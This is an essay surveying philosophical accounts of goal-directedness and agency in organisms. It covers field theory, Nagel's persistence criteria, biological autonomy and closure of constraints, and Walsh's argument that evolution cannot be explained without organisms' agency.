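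Babcock and McShea argue that field theory leaves room for agency because there are fields inside organisms as well as outside them. An organism directed only from outside would not be directing itself. They compare two swimmers moving steadily away from a beach, one carried by a rip current and the other escaping some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second is an exercise of agency, because the swimmer's own wants direct it. They suppose that a want is a large pattern of brain activity that directs the smaller motor centres within it, much as the sky directs the beetle. Agency is this internal control, and an organism with more layers of it can be more of an agent.

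Babcock and McShea accept the surprising consequence that a bacterium wandering where there is no gradient has more agency than one climbing towards food, because nothing outside is steering it. Similarly, a beetle has more agency with its eyes covered. In their view, organisms thrive by giving up some agency to their surroundings. Their view is consistent, but it separates agency from the successful pursuit of goals, which is what most people who call organisms agents have in mind. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, whose rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it, so their account does not single out organisms.

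### Marbles, death and the ground

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if nudged. If the bowl were filled with thick syrup, the marble would always move towards the bottom, and by the shortest path. It would therefore score close to 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures, far above the bacteria, although few people would say that it has a goal.

Babcock and McShea count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, though with hardly any agency. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) extends the account to evolution and finds that most proposed causes of evolutionary trends imply goal-directedness, which Pittendrigh and Mayr had both denied. Nagel thought a concept this broad would distinguish nothing, because nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium would qualify.

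He therefore added the condition that the variables must be independent of one another. The marble fails this condition because its position determines, by physical law, the force that pulls it back, whereas the temperature of a room doesn't determine what a heater does until somebody connects the two. Nagel's own example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. Before an engineer attaches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

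In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions of this condition and finds that each includes systems that are not goal-directed or excludes systems that are. One version requires two independent forces to restore the goal state. A steel pendulum swinging above a magnet satisfies it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Another requires the system's own structure to link disturbance to correction. The marble satisfies this one, because smashing the bowl destroys the link. Requiring more parts does not help, because one can always build a pendulum complicated enough to meet the requirement.

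DiFrisco and Gawne, who reject the thesis that organisms are agents, apply the same objection to living things. Animals eventually die, whatever their starting condition and despite many interruptions, and gravity keeps most of them near the ground. But a biologist would learn nothing from calling either outcome a goal.

Death is the weaker of the two examples. It is a reliable outcome, but Nagel's persistence requires compensating adjustments, and a hare that escapes a fox does not then adjust its behaviour to die some other way. Its wounds heal and it goes on feeding. Death passes only a loose version of the test, which counts any outcome that is hard to avoid as a goal. Staying near the ground is harder to exclude. Gravity brings a leaping hare back down, just as it brings back the marble, and Nagel needs the condition that Bedau could not repair to exclude that case.

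Bedau concludes that the missing condition is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, while the marble's rolling benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same rolling would benefit the animal and would serve a goal. This condition excludes death and the marble, but it requires an observer to know what is good for a creature before saying what its goals are.

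### Goals that do not exist

People can pursue things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler used such cases to argue against the feedback account, because an object that does not exist cannot send signals to correct anyone's course. The criteria of persistence and plasticity also fail here, since nobody can measure whether a knight is getting closer to a cup that does not exist. Okasha gives an example that doesn't involve human beliefs, a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

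A defender could reply that the salmon would have entered the stream if it had still been there. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, treats such "what if" statements as the evidence of a goal. If a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, so would the cheetah. This helps with the salmon, but the statements are hard to frame. Even if the stream is there, a dam or a bear may stop the salmon from reaching it. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the definition circular if "interferes" means "keeps the salmon from its goal". Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares this problem with philosophers' long struggle to define dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, by what would happen if, say, someone dropped it. Those definitions also tend to meet counterexamples or become circular or trivial.

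### One behaviour, many goals

Okasha's main objection is that a system's behaviour underdetermines its goal, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. In ordinary conditions, for example, the thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and equally well the goal of keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees. Holding a candle under the sensor distinguishes these two goals, because the heater switches off while the room grows cold. But this result also fits the goal of keeping a metal strip in the sensor at a certain curvature, and ruling that out would take another experiment.

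Lee and McShea's bacteria present the same difficulty. The attractant in the channel was something *E. coli* cannot use as food. The bacteria may have been seeking that substance, food, or a certain state of their own receptors. Moving the finish line changed their plasticity score, but their behavior did not show which line, if either, they were trying to reach.

Okasha thinks it is better to look inside the system than to rely on its behaviour. One possibility is that a goal-directed system contains a state that represents its goal, compares that state with how things are, and acts on the difference. The representation need not be conscious. This account fits the thermostat, which has a setting, and the salmon, which could carry a representation of a stream that no longer exists. It fits a tadpole less well, because something in the tadpole, presumably its genes, would have to represent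 the adult frog, and biologists and philosophers dispute whether genes represent anything. If there turns out to be no common internal feature, Okasha would conclude that the processes people call goal-directed have little in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

### Whether selection history fixes the goal

DiFrisco and Gawne hold that, except in animals with minds, an organism's goals are the outcomes for which natural selection favoured its traits. On this view, being goal-directed is the same as being adapted, and goals are tied to selected-effect functions. The view also explains why death is not a goal of organisms and why reaching the ground is not a goal of a leaping hare. Selection did not favour behaviour because it led to death, and it is gravity that brings the hare back down.

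It also explains mistakes. Some insects that normally lay their eggs in water lay them on panes of glass or car bonnets, apparently because the flat surface looks like water to them. Biologists call this an ecological trap, where a cue that used to indicate good habitat now leads animals to worse habitat than they could have found elsewhere. An insect that flew to bonnets from every side, and came back whenever the wind blew it off, would show persistence and plasticity towards bonnets. Judged by its behaviour alone, it would have succeeded, but given its history it has failed, because selection favoured the response for getting eggs into water.

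The mating behaviour of male *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials, is a hard case for identifying goals by what seems good for the animal. In the breeding season the males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, heavy loads of parasites, liver damage and internal bleeding, and they die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. The frenzy does the male no good, so it is unclear whether it has a goal under Bedau's criterion, unless leaving offspring counts as a benefit to him. For DiFrisco and Gawne, whether the frenzy is adaptive depends on whether males that behave this way leave more offspring than males that do not, and biologists can test this by counting the offspring.

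The count would show why the behaviour evolved, but not what a male is doing at a given moment, such as which female he is heading for. Goals and selected functions can also differ. Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the brightness around them constant. Okasha notes that selection probably favoured the movement because of something correlated with brightness, such as safety from predators. DiFrisco and Gawne can allow for this, because they accept that selection often produces mechanisms tuned to one component of fitness. But then an observer has to study the mechanism as well as its history to learn what guides the plankton's movement.

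Evolutionary history narrows the candidates for an organism's goal but still leaves the goal underdetermined. The insect's ancestors reached a shiny surface, which was water, and laid eggs there, and the eggs hatched. Each step contributed to their fitness, and Okasha points out that calling one effect in such a chain *the* function is partly a matter of convention. Equating goal-directedness with adaptation is also too broad, as Mayr complained of Monod's definition. It is also too narrow for anyone who thinks the chemists' hare would have goals, because that hare has no ancestors.

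A thermostat has no ancestors either, and its goal comes from the people who made it and set the dial. Fulda argues that persistence and plasticity are the marks of purposive systems. He accepts that thermostats are purposive but denies that they are agents, because he holds that agents determine their own goals. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 18, the thermostat pursues the new temperature as persistently as the old one, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone what would make a goal its own.

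## Autonomy as the mark of an organism

Theorists of biological autonomy call a system autonomous if its parts keep the whole in existence by maintaining one another. A bacterium that can no longer take in food eventually falls apart, whereas a thermostat goes on existing whether or not it keeps the room at 20 degrees. These theorists think this difference explains why the bacterium's goals are its own and the thermostat's are not.

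### Kant's circle

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant held that in an organised being, everything is both an end and a means. A tree, for example, grows leaves, which in turn keep the tree alive. The wheels of a watch move one another but do not make one another.

Kant did not claim to know that trees have purposes. Moss illustrates his reasoning with things on a desk. If one falls off, we explain it by a law we already have, the law of gravity. Kant called this determining judgement. If one takes off and heads for the window, we have no law that covers the case, so we judge that it is acting for a purpose of its own. Kant called this reflecting judgement, and he thought it could guide research without establishing what the thing really is. Anatomists needed it because they have to ask what each part is for. He advised them to pursue mechanical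 explanation as far as it would go, while taking the organism's original organisation as given. He thought the limits of human understanding would always prevent us from explaining that organisation mechanically.

Kant's position is therefore closer to the organism-as-agent heuristic than to the thesis that organisms are agents. Today's theorists of autonomy want to go further and describe the circle in physical terms, so that purposiveness becomes a fact about the organism. Moss asks whether their concept describes such a fact or is still only a guide to reflection. The answer depends largely on how precisely these theorists can define the circle.

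### Closure in a single cell

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things "autopoietic", or self-making. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that this left unclear which things in a cell form the circle of self-production. Their answer starts from the concept of a constraint, which is anything that changes a process without being changed by it.

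Lactase, an enzyme in some bacteria, splits the sugar lactose. Without an enzyme, this kind of reaction can be too slow to matter much to a living thing. Lactase binds to the lactose, speeds up the reaction and then returns to its original state. The reaction uses up the lactose but not the lactase, so the lactase is a constraint on the reaction. This holds only over the time the reaction takes, because enzymes decay over longer periods and the cell has to replace them.

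Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, assemble new enzymes by following messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. Assembly does not use up the ribosomes or the RNA, so both are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on both. But ribosomes decay too. They are made partly of RNA, which the enzyme RNA polymerase copies from the cell's DNA. Ribosomes in turn assemble RNA polymerase, so each helps maintain the other.

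Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed if every member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. The set must not divide into two separate closed sets, and it must include every constraint in the same web of mutual dependence. A whole cell is therefore closed, but its ribosomes and RNA polymerase are not closed on their own, and neither are a heart and lungs. The cell is closed only in this sense, because matter and energy constantly flow through it.

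The definition was meant to exclude other natural cycles. According to *A Tale of Two Principles*, a 2026 article on theories of biological organisation, earlier versions could not clearly distinguish a living cell from a candle flame or the water cycle. The definition now easily excludes the water cycle. Clouds, rain and rivers are stages of one process, not constraints on it. The ground and the sun constrain the process, but it does not produce them.

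A flame is harder to exclude because it helps keep itself burning: its heat vaporises more wax, and its rising gases draw in fresh air. The rising current might count as a constraint, as might a hurricane's rotating winds. But closure requires several constraints that maintain one another, and a flame seems to have only one. This distinction is weak, because an observer who divided the current into parts might find several. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that many simple, non-living systems satisfy the definition. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but concede that simpler kinds of self-determination in systems like these remain controversial.

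Montévil and Mossio hold that every organism is closed, but they do not treat closure as sufficient for being an organism. They allow that other things, perhaps including ecosystems, may also be closed.

### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for agency: individuality, normativity and what they call interactional asymmetry.

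A system has individuality if the system itself, rather than an observer, sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. A cell has individuality because it makes its own membrane, unlike a gas, which has its limits set by its container.

Normativity means that a system's activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A planet's motion is not normative in this sense, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions, because no norm of hers applies to them.

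Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting. Barandiaran and his co-authors found this condition difficult to define. An agent need not supply most of the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can one always find the agent by measuring which side influences the other more. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way, except for a split second at the start. They therefore define asymmetry by the system's power to change the terms of the interaction:

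dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in response to the states of both. In the third, the system changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q, for a limited time T. The diver makes such a change when her legs push her from solid ground into free fall, although gravity causes nearly all of the motion that follows. The person who slips does not. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete.

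A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It produces its own boundary, it drives its own movement, and the movement helps to keep it alive.

### From staying alive to having goals

A cell is always decaying, so it has to keep working to exist. Some conditions are good for its survival and others are bad, whatever an observer may want from it. Theorists of autonomy derive the cell's goals from this difference. Fulda quotes Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book on biological autonomy, which takes "the maintenance of the whole organization" to be the natural goal of an agent's activities. The explanation is circular but involves no backward causation, since taking in food today keeps the cell alive to take in food tomorrow.

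By the same reasoning, Montévil and Mossio hold that a constraint has a function if it belongs to a closed organisation. A heart's function is to pump because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. This would be true even of the chemists' hare. The theory therefore gives defenders of the organisms-are-agents thesis the account of goals they need, one that depends only on how an organism works now.

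It is less clear that a need amounts to a norm. A cell disintegrates if it stops working and a fire goes out without enough air, and both are causal facts. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that the cell's own organisation counteracts the threat of disintegration. This does distinguish cells from most fires, but a critic can accept that and still deny that the cell *ought* to do anything.

These theorists also distinguish agency from autonomy. They define agency as the part of self-maintenance that controls exchanges with the surroundings. A cell that repairs its DNA is maintaining itself, but the repair is not agency because it does not deal with the outside world. Pumping ions out of the cell against their natural flow involves agency, whereas water seeping in by osmosis does not. The 2025 article *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* connects autonomy and agency by arguing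 that a cell's capacity to do the physical work of building itself also lets it do work on its environment.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote "Defining Agency", had earlier pointed out that a system could produce itself in steady surroundings and still be unable to cope with change. He therefore required adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct a drift towards the limits of survival. *An Evolutionary Story of Agency*, a 2026 book by Álvaro Moreno and Juli Peretó, follows agency from bacteria to plants and animals, and treats animals as the most complex agents. Barandiaran and colleagues think that patterns of brain activity or social habits might also sustain themselves, so they do not restrict agency to living things. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, however, concludes that machines are unlikely to have agency of their own.

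### Does the theory need the word "agency"?

Someone could accept everything above about enzymes, ribosomes and ion pumps and still see no reason to call the cell an agent. The chemistry explains how the cell maintains itself, and "regulation" already describes how it responds to its surroundings. DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* that established biology explains such phenomena better without the concept of agency.

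A defender can reply that "agency" identifies a real group of cases. It distinguishes a bacterium's swimming from its drifting in a current, and a person's reaching for a cup from her tremor. "Regulation" alone does not, since thermostats regulate too. This reply justifies using the word, because a classification can be useful even if it explains nothing further, but it does not show that biologists who leave the word out are missing a cause.

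Fulda makes a related point, although he believes that organisms are agents. He thinks a scientific account of agency must both find a place for agency among physical causes and show that explanations by goals are indispensable. He calls the theory of autonomy a constitutive account because it defines agents by their internal organisation. In his view, it finds a place for agency among physical causes but turns explanation by goals into ordinary causal explanation.

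One of his two main reasons is that self-maintenance is too narrow a goal. An animal can try to catch an insect, fail, and live on, and an organ can malfunction without killing the animal. Barandiaran and colleagues partly answer this by allowing norms to be met to different degrees and not requiring every failure to threaten the agent's life directly. Missing an insect brings the animal slightly closer to starvation. This answer works for feeding but not for pursuits that contribute nothing to survival.

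Fulda's other reason is that a description of the pathway that turns a bacterium towards glucose explains how it moved, but not why it might have reached the glucose another way if that pathway had failed. He thinks only the bacterium's goal explains that. He prefers Denis Walsh's dynamical account, which defines an agent by how it behaves. On this account, an agent has goals, a repertoire of possible responses, and surroundings that offer it affordances, meaning features that help or hinder it in reaching those goals. It tends to do whatever its goal requires in the circumstances. The account makes goals central to the explanation but leaves out what inside the organism makes such behaviour possible.

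Fulda proposes combining the two accounts, on the model of physics. Physicists define viscosity as a liquid's resistance to flow, so honey, water and milk all have it although their molecules differ. The molecules explain how each liquid resists flowing, but they are not part of the definition. Similarly, biologists could define agency by behaviour, as Walsh does, and use closure of constraints to explain how organisms behave that way.

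One problem with the proposal is that if closure no longer defines agency, it can no longer be used to exclude thermostats. Fulda excludes them because of where their goals came from, not how they behave, and he accepts that a behavioural definition will leave borderline cases. His argument that goals are indispensable is also questionable, because a complete description of the bacterium would include its alternative pathways and so would predict what it would do if one failed. Citing the goal makes the explanation much shorter, but that may be only a convenience.

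### A parasite and a worker bee

A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food its host has digested. This dependence does not count against its autonomy, because every organism needs something from its surroundings. The worm's cells make their own enzymes and membranes, and the host does not need the worm, so the two are separate closed systems.

Partners that need each other are harder to separate, because the largest closed system then includes both. Montévil and Mossio suggest locating the boundary between them by counting dependencies between constraints. Let K(V) be the number of these dependencies within a volume V that grows outwards from a point inside one partner. K(V) should rise steeply until V contains all of that partner, then level off, and rise again when V reaches the other. The flat stretch marks the boundary. So far they have illustrated this only with two imaginary cells.

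Viruses are a harder case for the definition. Inside a human cell, poliovirus RNA directs the cell's ribosomes to make a viral enzyme, which copies the viral RNA. The RNA and the enzyme are each a constraint on the other's production, so together they seem to satisfy the definition of closure, with the ribosomes as an outside condition. Outside a cell, the virus maintains nothing. Defenders could accept that the virus is closed while it replicates, or they could add to the definition a requirement that closed systems run their own metabolism.

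Most worker honeybees never reproduce, which is consistent with the theory because a worker's body maintains itself whether or not she has young. But the theory has difficulty explaining why she stings. When she stings a mammal, the barbs catch in its skin, the sting tears out of her body and she dies. If her goal is to maintain herself, stinging defeats it, yet stinging looks like one of the clearest examples of a bee acting for a purpose.

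The obvious solution is that the sting serves the colony. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose testing whether a thing would survive and reproduce if moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Colonies pass this test. It is less certain whether a colony is closed. Montévil and Mossio judge that people in a group where some hunt and others cook probably depend on one another too indirectly to form a single closed system. But they mention an ant and its colony as a possible case of one closed system inside another.

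Even if the colony is closed, this solution makes the sting the colony's action, or part of it, and leaves open whether it is also the bee's. Reproduction raises the same problem in animals that live alone. Male *Antechinus* mate themselves to death, and mating does nothing to maintain them. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed in 2011 that parents and offspring belong to one organisation that maintains itself across generations, and that reproductive organs have functions within it. That would give mating a purpose, but mating would then maintain a line of descent rather than the individual animal, whose autonomy was supposed to make its goals its own.

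## The argument that evolution cannot be explained without organisms' agency

Male *Antechinus* are less of a problem for Denis Walsh than for the theorists of autonomy. He identifies an animal's goals by how it behaves, so a male can have the goal of mating even though mating kills him. Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek use this idea of agency to argue that biologists cannot fully explain evolution if they leave out organisms' goal-directed activity.

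### Agency without a mind

Walsh wrote in 2015 that biologists "have an animadversion to purpose" (quoted in John Templeton Foundation 2023). One reason for this aversion is that many biologists trace every phenomenon back to molecules. Molecules have no purposes, so it is hard to see where an organism's purposes would come from.

In 2022 Sultan, Moczek and Walsh formally defined agency, Sultan's term for organisms' self-regulation, as "the capacity of a system to participate in its own persistence". The system does this, and keeps itself in working order, by regulating how it is built and what it does. They add that agency implies "neither intention nor consciousness". The John Templeton Foundation survey treats this definition as typical of the field.

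The important word in the 2022 definition is "regulating". A plant that wilts in dry soil only changes, while one that closes its leaf pores regulates its water loss. Like the concept of an intelligent agent, the definition covers single cells. Some scientists think agency requires more than regulation. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that he understands agency as the capacity to act "for reasons" of one's own. A plant that closes its pores meets the 2022 definition, but it is much less clear that it has reasons.

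### What genes leave unexplained

Sultan, Moczek and Walsh argue that gene-centred research keeps falling short in explaining how phenotypes come about, how offspring inherit traits, and where new traits come from. They say they want to show these gaps without diminishing the research.

A gene's effect on the phenotype depends on other genes, the cell and the surroundings. In his review of Walsh's 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, the philosopher John Dupré singles out Walsh's argument from this fact as one of the book's most original. Walsh imagines a defender of gene-centred biology who treats genes as signals that act as commands. Walsh replies that the control runs the other way, because developing organisms get reliable results in unpredictable conditions by regulating their genes. His most extreme example is the single-celled *Oxytricha trifallax*, which cuts out more than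 90 per cent of the DNA in its working genome and rearranges the rest. This shows how much a cell can change its own DNA. But the cell does so with molecules it made using DNA, so which one directs the other depends on where in this cycle one starts.

Parents also pass on more than genes. An egg contains proteins and chemical marks that affect which genes are active, and many parents choose or build the place where their young grow up. Walsh concludes that genes are important in making offspring resemble their parents, but that biologists cannot separate their contribution from that of the rest of the developing system. He concedes that the success of the Modern Synthesis has earned gene-centred biologists the right to define inheritance as the transmission of genes. They can also reply that causes that act together can still make separate differences. A hare needs a whole working body to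 grow a coat, yet variation in *Agouti* still explains why some hares stay brown in winter. The gene-centred account therefore leaves something out only where relatives resemble one another in ways that do not follow their genes.

The origin of new traits is the most serious of the three problems. Natural selection, migration and genetic drift (random change in how common a variant is) can spread, move or remove existing variants, but they cannot create new ones. In the standard account, new variants come from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Walsh (2014) argues in *The Affordance Landscape* that this account makes complex change hard to explain. A larger muscle needs firmer attachments to bone, more blood vessels and more nerve fibres. If each of these needed its own chance mutation, the combination might never arise. But the body adjusts its other parts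 to the larger muscle without further genetic change, which the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard calls phenotypic accommodation. A mutation that alters one part can therefore still produce a working animal.

Biologists on all sides can accept that bodies adjust in this way. The dispute is over whether the adjustments are themselves evolution. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls novelties that arise through phenotypic plasticity "mere ecological events" because they do not alter the eggs and sperm. Walsh answers that any such change is evolutionary if it is stable from one generation to the next. If every generation carries the same loads, for example, every generation will grow the same muscles. Whether to call that inheritance is partly a matter of words. It matters more whether such changes can build on one another over many generations, as genetic changes do, and stability alone does not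 show that they can.

### Goals, repertoires and affordances

Walsh defines an agent by its goals, its repertoire of possible responses and the affordances of its surroundings. He defines a goal much as Nagel did, as an end state that a system would still have reached in a range of other circumstances. He takes the term "affordance" from the psychologist James J. Gibson, who used it for what the surroundings offer a particular animal, whether helpful or harmful.

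Walsh illustrates affordances with a porpoise and a paramecium, a single-celled creature about a fifth of a millimetre long. Both swim, but water is a different medium for each. Physicists express the difference with the Reynolds number:

Re = vL/ν

Here v is the swimmer's speed, L is its length, and ν is the water's viscosity divided by its density, roughly 0.000001 square metres per second. A porpoise 1.5 metres long, moving at 2 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 3 million, while a paramecium moving at a millimetre per second has one of about 0.2. The porpoise can glide between strokes of its tail, but a paramecium that tried to glide would stop almost at once, as a person would in corn syrup, so it spirals forward by beating bands of hairs.

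The same water therefore poses different problems for the two animals, and what counts as a solution depends on which animal has to swim. But a dead porpoise sinking to the sea floor also has a Reynolds number, so a relation between body and water is not enough to show that goals are involved. Walsh agrees, and holds that water affords swimming only to something with a goal that swimming would serve.

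Biologists often picture adaptation as movement over an adaptive landscape, where each point is a possible phenotype and its height is that phenotype's fitness. This landscape is usually assumed to exist independently of the organisms moving over it. Walsh wants to replace it with an affordance landscape, which shifts whenever the organisms change. He cites Campbell Rolian and colleagues, who argue that selection for running on two legs gave human ancestors a longer, stronger big toe and shorter outer toes. Hands and feet develop in similar ways, so the hands changed too. Stronger thumbs and shorter fingers allowed a precise grip, which made it possible to use stones that were already in the environment as tools.

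This is good evidence that organisms and their affordances change together. It is weaker evidence for agency, because selection on the feet reshaped the hand, and goals played a part only later, when somebody picked up a stone. Walsh's other main example, the origin of animals, has the same weakness. He cites evidence that a rise in calcium in the Precambrian seas made single cells stick together, and that physical forces then shaped the clumps into tubes and layers of tissue. On this account, sea chemistry started the change, and the organisms' new opportunities followed from it.

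### Object theories and agent theories

Walsh believes that standard evolutionary theory cannot adequately account for affordances because it is what he calls an object theory. In an object theory, the laws and the range of possible states are fixed in advance, and objects change only when something outside them acts on them. Newton's physics is the model for this kind of theory. The law of gravity explains how the planets move, but their movements do not explain why the law is what it is.

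In what Walsh calls an agent theory (2015, chapter "Object and agent"), the members of the system start changes themselves. These changes alter both their conditions and what they can do next, so the agents and their conditions help to explain each other.

Organisms in standard theory do look like objects in this sense, because selection, drift and mutation all happen to them. Yet evolutionary biologists have long used models in which the fitness of a phenotype depends on how many other organisms share it, so the adaptive landscape changes as the population does. Walsh allows that the landscape could also change when organisms alter their surroundings, and could even be drawn as the organisms experience it, but he thinks it would still leave out their purposes. He also accepts that his own metaphor "earns its keep" only if those purposes make a decisive contribution to evolution. Since an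 object theory with a changing landscape can represent two-way causation, the case for an agent theory has to rest instead on an argument that goals explain something.

### Natural selection as a sum of lives

Walsh argues that natural selection is not a cause at all, in reply to a critic who might object that selection already explains evolution. If 100 dark mice and 100 pale ones live on black lava, and owls and other hazards kill 40 of the dark mice and 60 of the pale ones, the dark share of the population rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Walsh holds that selection is not a further force, beyond what happened to each mouse, that pushed the population towards darkness. Dupré compares this to the pressure of a gas on its container, which is nothing beyond the impacts of single molecules, though physicists can predict it precisely.

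In *Of Mice and Metaphysics*, Haug uses the dark fur of rock pocket mice to defend the opposite view. He argues that selection is a causal process in the population, and that events in the lives of individual mice realise it without making it redundant. The comparison with a gas can support Haug as well as Walsh. Pressure consists of impacts but can still cause a tank to burst, so being made up of smaller events does not stop something from being a cause.

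Dupré offers a different reason for doubting that selection causes adaptation. Selection can favour a well-adapted phenotype only after something else has produced one. A defender of selection can accept this for any single step but reply that selection helps produce adaptations over many steps. By making a useful variant common, it makes the next useful mutation far more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. Dupré thinks this defence depends on the claim that small random mutations are enough to take a population from any phenotype to any other, which he regards as increasingly hard to support.

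Even if Walsh is right about selection, it does not follow that organisms are agents. Replacing one large cause, selection, with many small causes in individual lives does not show that any of the small causes is a goal. They include a mouse's run to its burrow, but also its colour and its chance encounters with owls.

### How a goal might explain

Walsh had already set out in *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) how goals explain. He thinks they do so without causing anything, through two relations between a goal and the means to it. A goal "hypothetically necessitates" a means if, in the circumstances, the goal would not come about without it. A means "conduces" to a goal if it would reliably bring the goal about across a range of circumstances.

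Walsh's muscle example can be explained in two ways. When an animal carries heavier loads, its muscle thickens and new capillaries grow into it. The mechanistic explanation is that the thicker muscle runs short of oxygen and its cells release a protein that makes nearby capillaries sprout. The other explanation is that the capillaries grew in order to keep the muscle supplied.

1. To explain an event, one must cite something with which it is linked in a stable way across a range of circumstances, and show how the link works.
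2. The growth of the capillaries has such a link with a mechanism, since without the protein they would not have sprouted.
3. It also has such a link with a goal. If a different part of the muscle had needed oxygen, capillaries would have grown there, and if one route had been blocked, the body would have supplied the muscle by another.
4. The mechanism explains how the capillaries grew but leaves out their link with the goal, so neither explanation can replace the other.
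5. Goal-directed responses like this one affect which traits organisms have, which traits recur in their offspring, and which ones selection can favour.
6. A theory of evolution that leaves out goals therefore leaves something unexplained.

Nobody is likely to dispute the protein's role, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the other steps.

A critic can deny that a stable link is enough for an explanation and insist that only causes explain. Falling barometers go with coming storms but do not explain them. Walsh can answer that an explanatory link must survive interference, and the barometer's link does not, since pushing its needle does not bring on a storm. But this test is difficult to apply to goals. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its goal only by altering the mechanism. Nobody knows how to change what an animal's capillaries are "for" without also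 changing its machinery, so it is hard to test whether their growth follows the goal or only the machinery.

A critic can also deny that capillary growth is linked to the goal at all. Tumours release the same protein and acquire a blood supply, so capillaries grow in response to the protein even when this does not help the animal. Walsh requires a goal to be reached only across some range of circumstances, so he can treat the tumour as outside that range, just as a shiny car bonnet is outside the range in which an insect's egg-laying succeeds. This reply is fair, but the claim cannot be checked until the range is specified.

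The blocked route raises a more technical problem. If the body could have supplied the muscle either by growing new capillaries or by widening old vessels, the new capillaries were not strictly necessary for the goal. The more ways an organism has to reach a goal, the less often any one of them is necessary. Conducing to a goal is a weaker relation than being necessary for it, and fits such cases better. But then the goal explains only why the body did something that would supply the muscle, and we need the mechanism to explain why it grew capillaries.

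Most critics will focus on the claim that a description of the mechanism leaves something out. Walsh here opposes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who holds that no event can have two complete and independent explanations, a principle he calls explanatory exclusion. A critic can side with Kim and repeat the objection to Fulda's argument about the bacterium, that a full description of the mechanism would cover the alternative routes too. Walsh's best answer is that this description would be a long list that didn't show what its entries have in common, which is that the muscle gets its oxygen. Someone who knew only the list might miss this real pattern. To reject this step, a critic must hold that noticing the pattern is only a convenience, or that natural selection explains the pattern without any appeal to what the organism is doing now.

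Almost everyone accepts that what organisms do affects whether they survive, so it is hard to deny that flexible responses affect evolution. But a critic can deny that biologists need the concept of a goal to describe this effect. A biologist can include a norm of reaction in a model without asking what the organism is trying to achieve. DiFrisco and Gawne add in *Biological agency* that the agential perspective lacks a research programme that could test its claims.

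### Two maps of evolution

Walsh and Greg Rupik are more conciliatory in *The Agential Perspective* (2023). They compare the Modern Synthesis and the agential perspective to two maps of the same territory. They borrow the philosopher Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther's idea of a countermap, a second map set against an established one to compare what each represents. For example, an underground railway map is excellent for changing trains but misleading about distances, and comparing it with a street map of the same city shows what it distorts.

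Walsh and Rupik credit the Modern Synthesis with an "impressively comprehensive" view of how populations change. The same equations apply to hares, oaks and bacteria. But they think it achieves this generality by badly distorting the biological processes that contribute to evolution. The agential perspective may give a more accurate but less general picture of those processes.

This is a weaker claim than the one in Walsh's book. If each map has its uses, standard theory is a good theory of some things and not simply the wrong kind of theory. Walsh and Rupik also warn against mistaking a feature of a map for a feature of the world, and they accuse defenders of the Modern Synthesis of doing so. The same warning applies to the goals on the agential map. A biologist could find that map useful for studying development and still doubt that organisms really have goals. The map's usefulness would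 then support the organism-as-agent heuristic but not the thesis that organisms are agents.

Dupré is about as sympathetic a reader as Walsh could expect, since he is more sceptical than Walsh about the achievements of the Modern Synthesis. He calls Walsh's book important and its arguments for seeing organisms as agents "worthy of very serious attention". But he is not yet fully convinced by all its central theses, and he predicts that few people will accept both Walsh's attack on standard theory and his replacement for it. He points out that Walsh's account of adaptation is Lamarckian in the popular sense, because in it organisms pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. He was therefore surprised that Walsh says so little about epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence, which might explain how organisms do this. Dupré considers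 it beyond serious dispute that organisms can respond to their conditions in new ways and pass on some of the results. He thinks it is still an open question how far this capacity extends, and Walsh's account of adaptation requires it to extend far.

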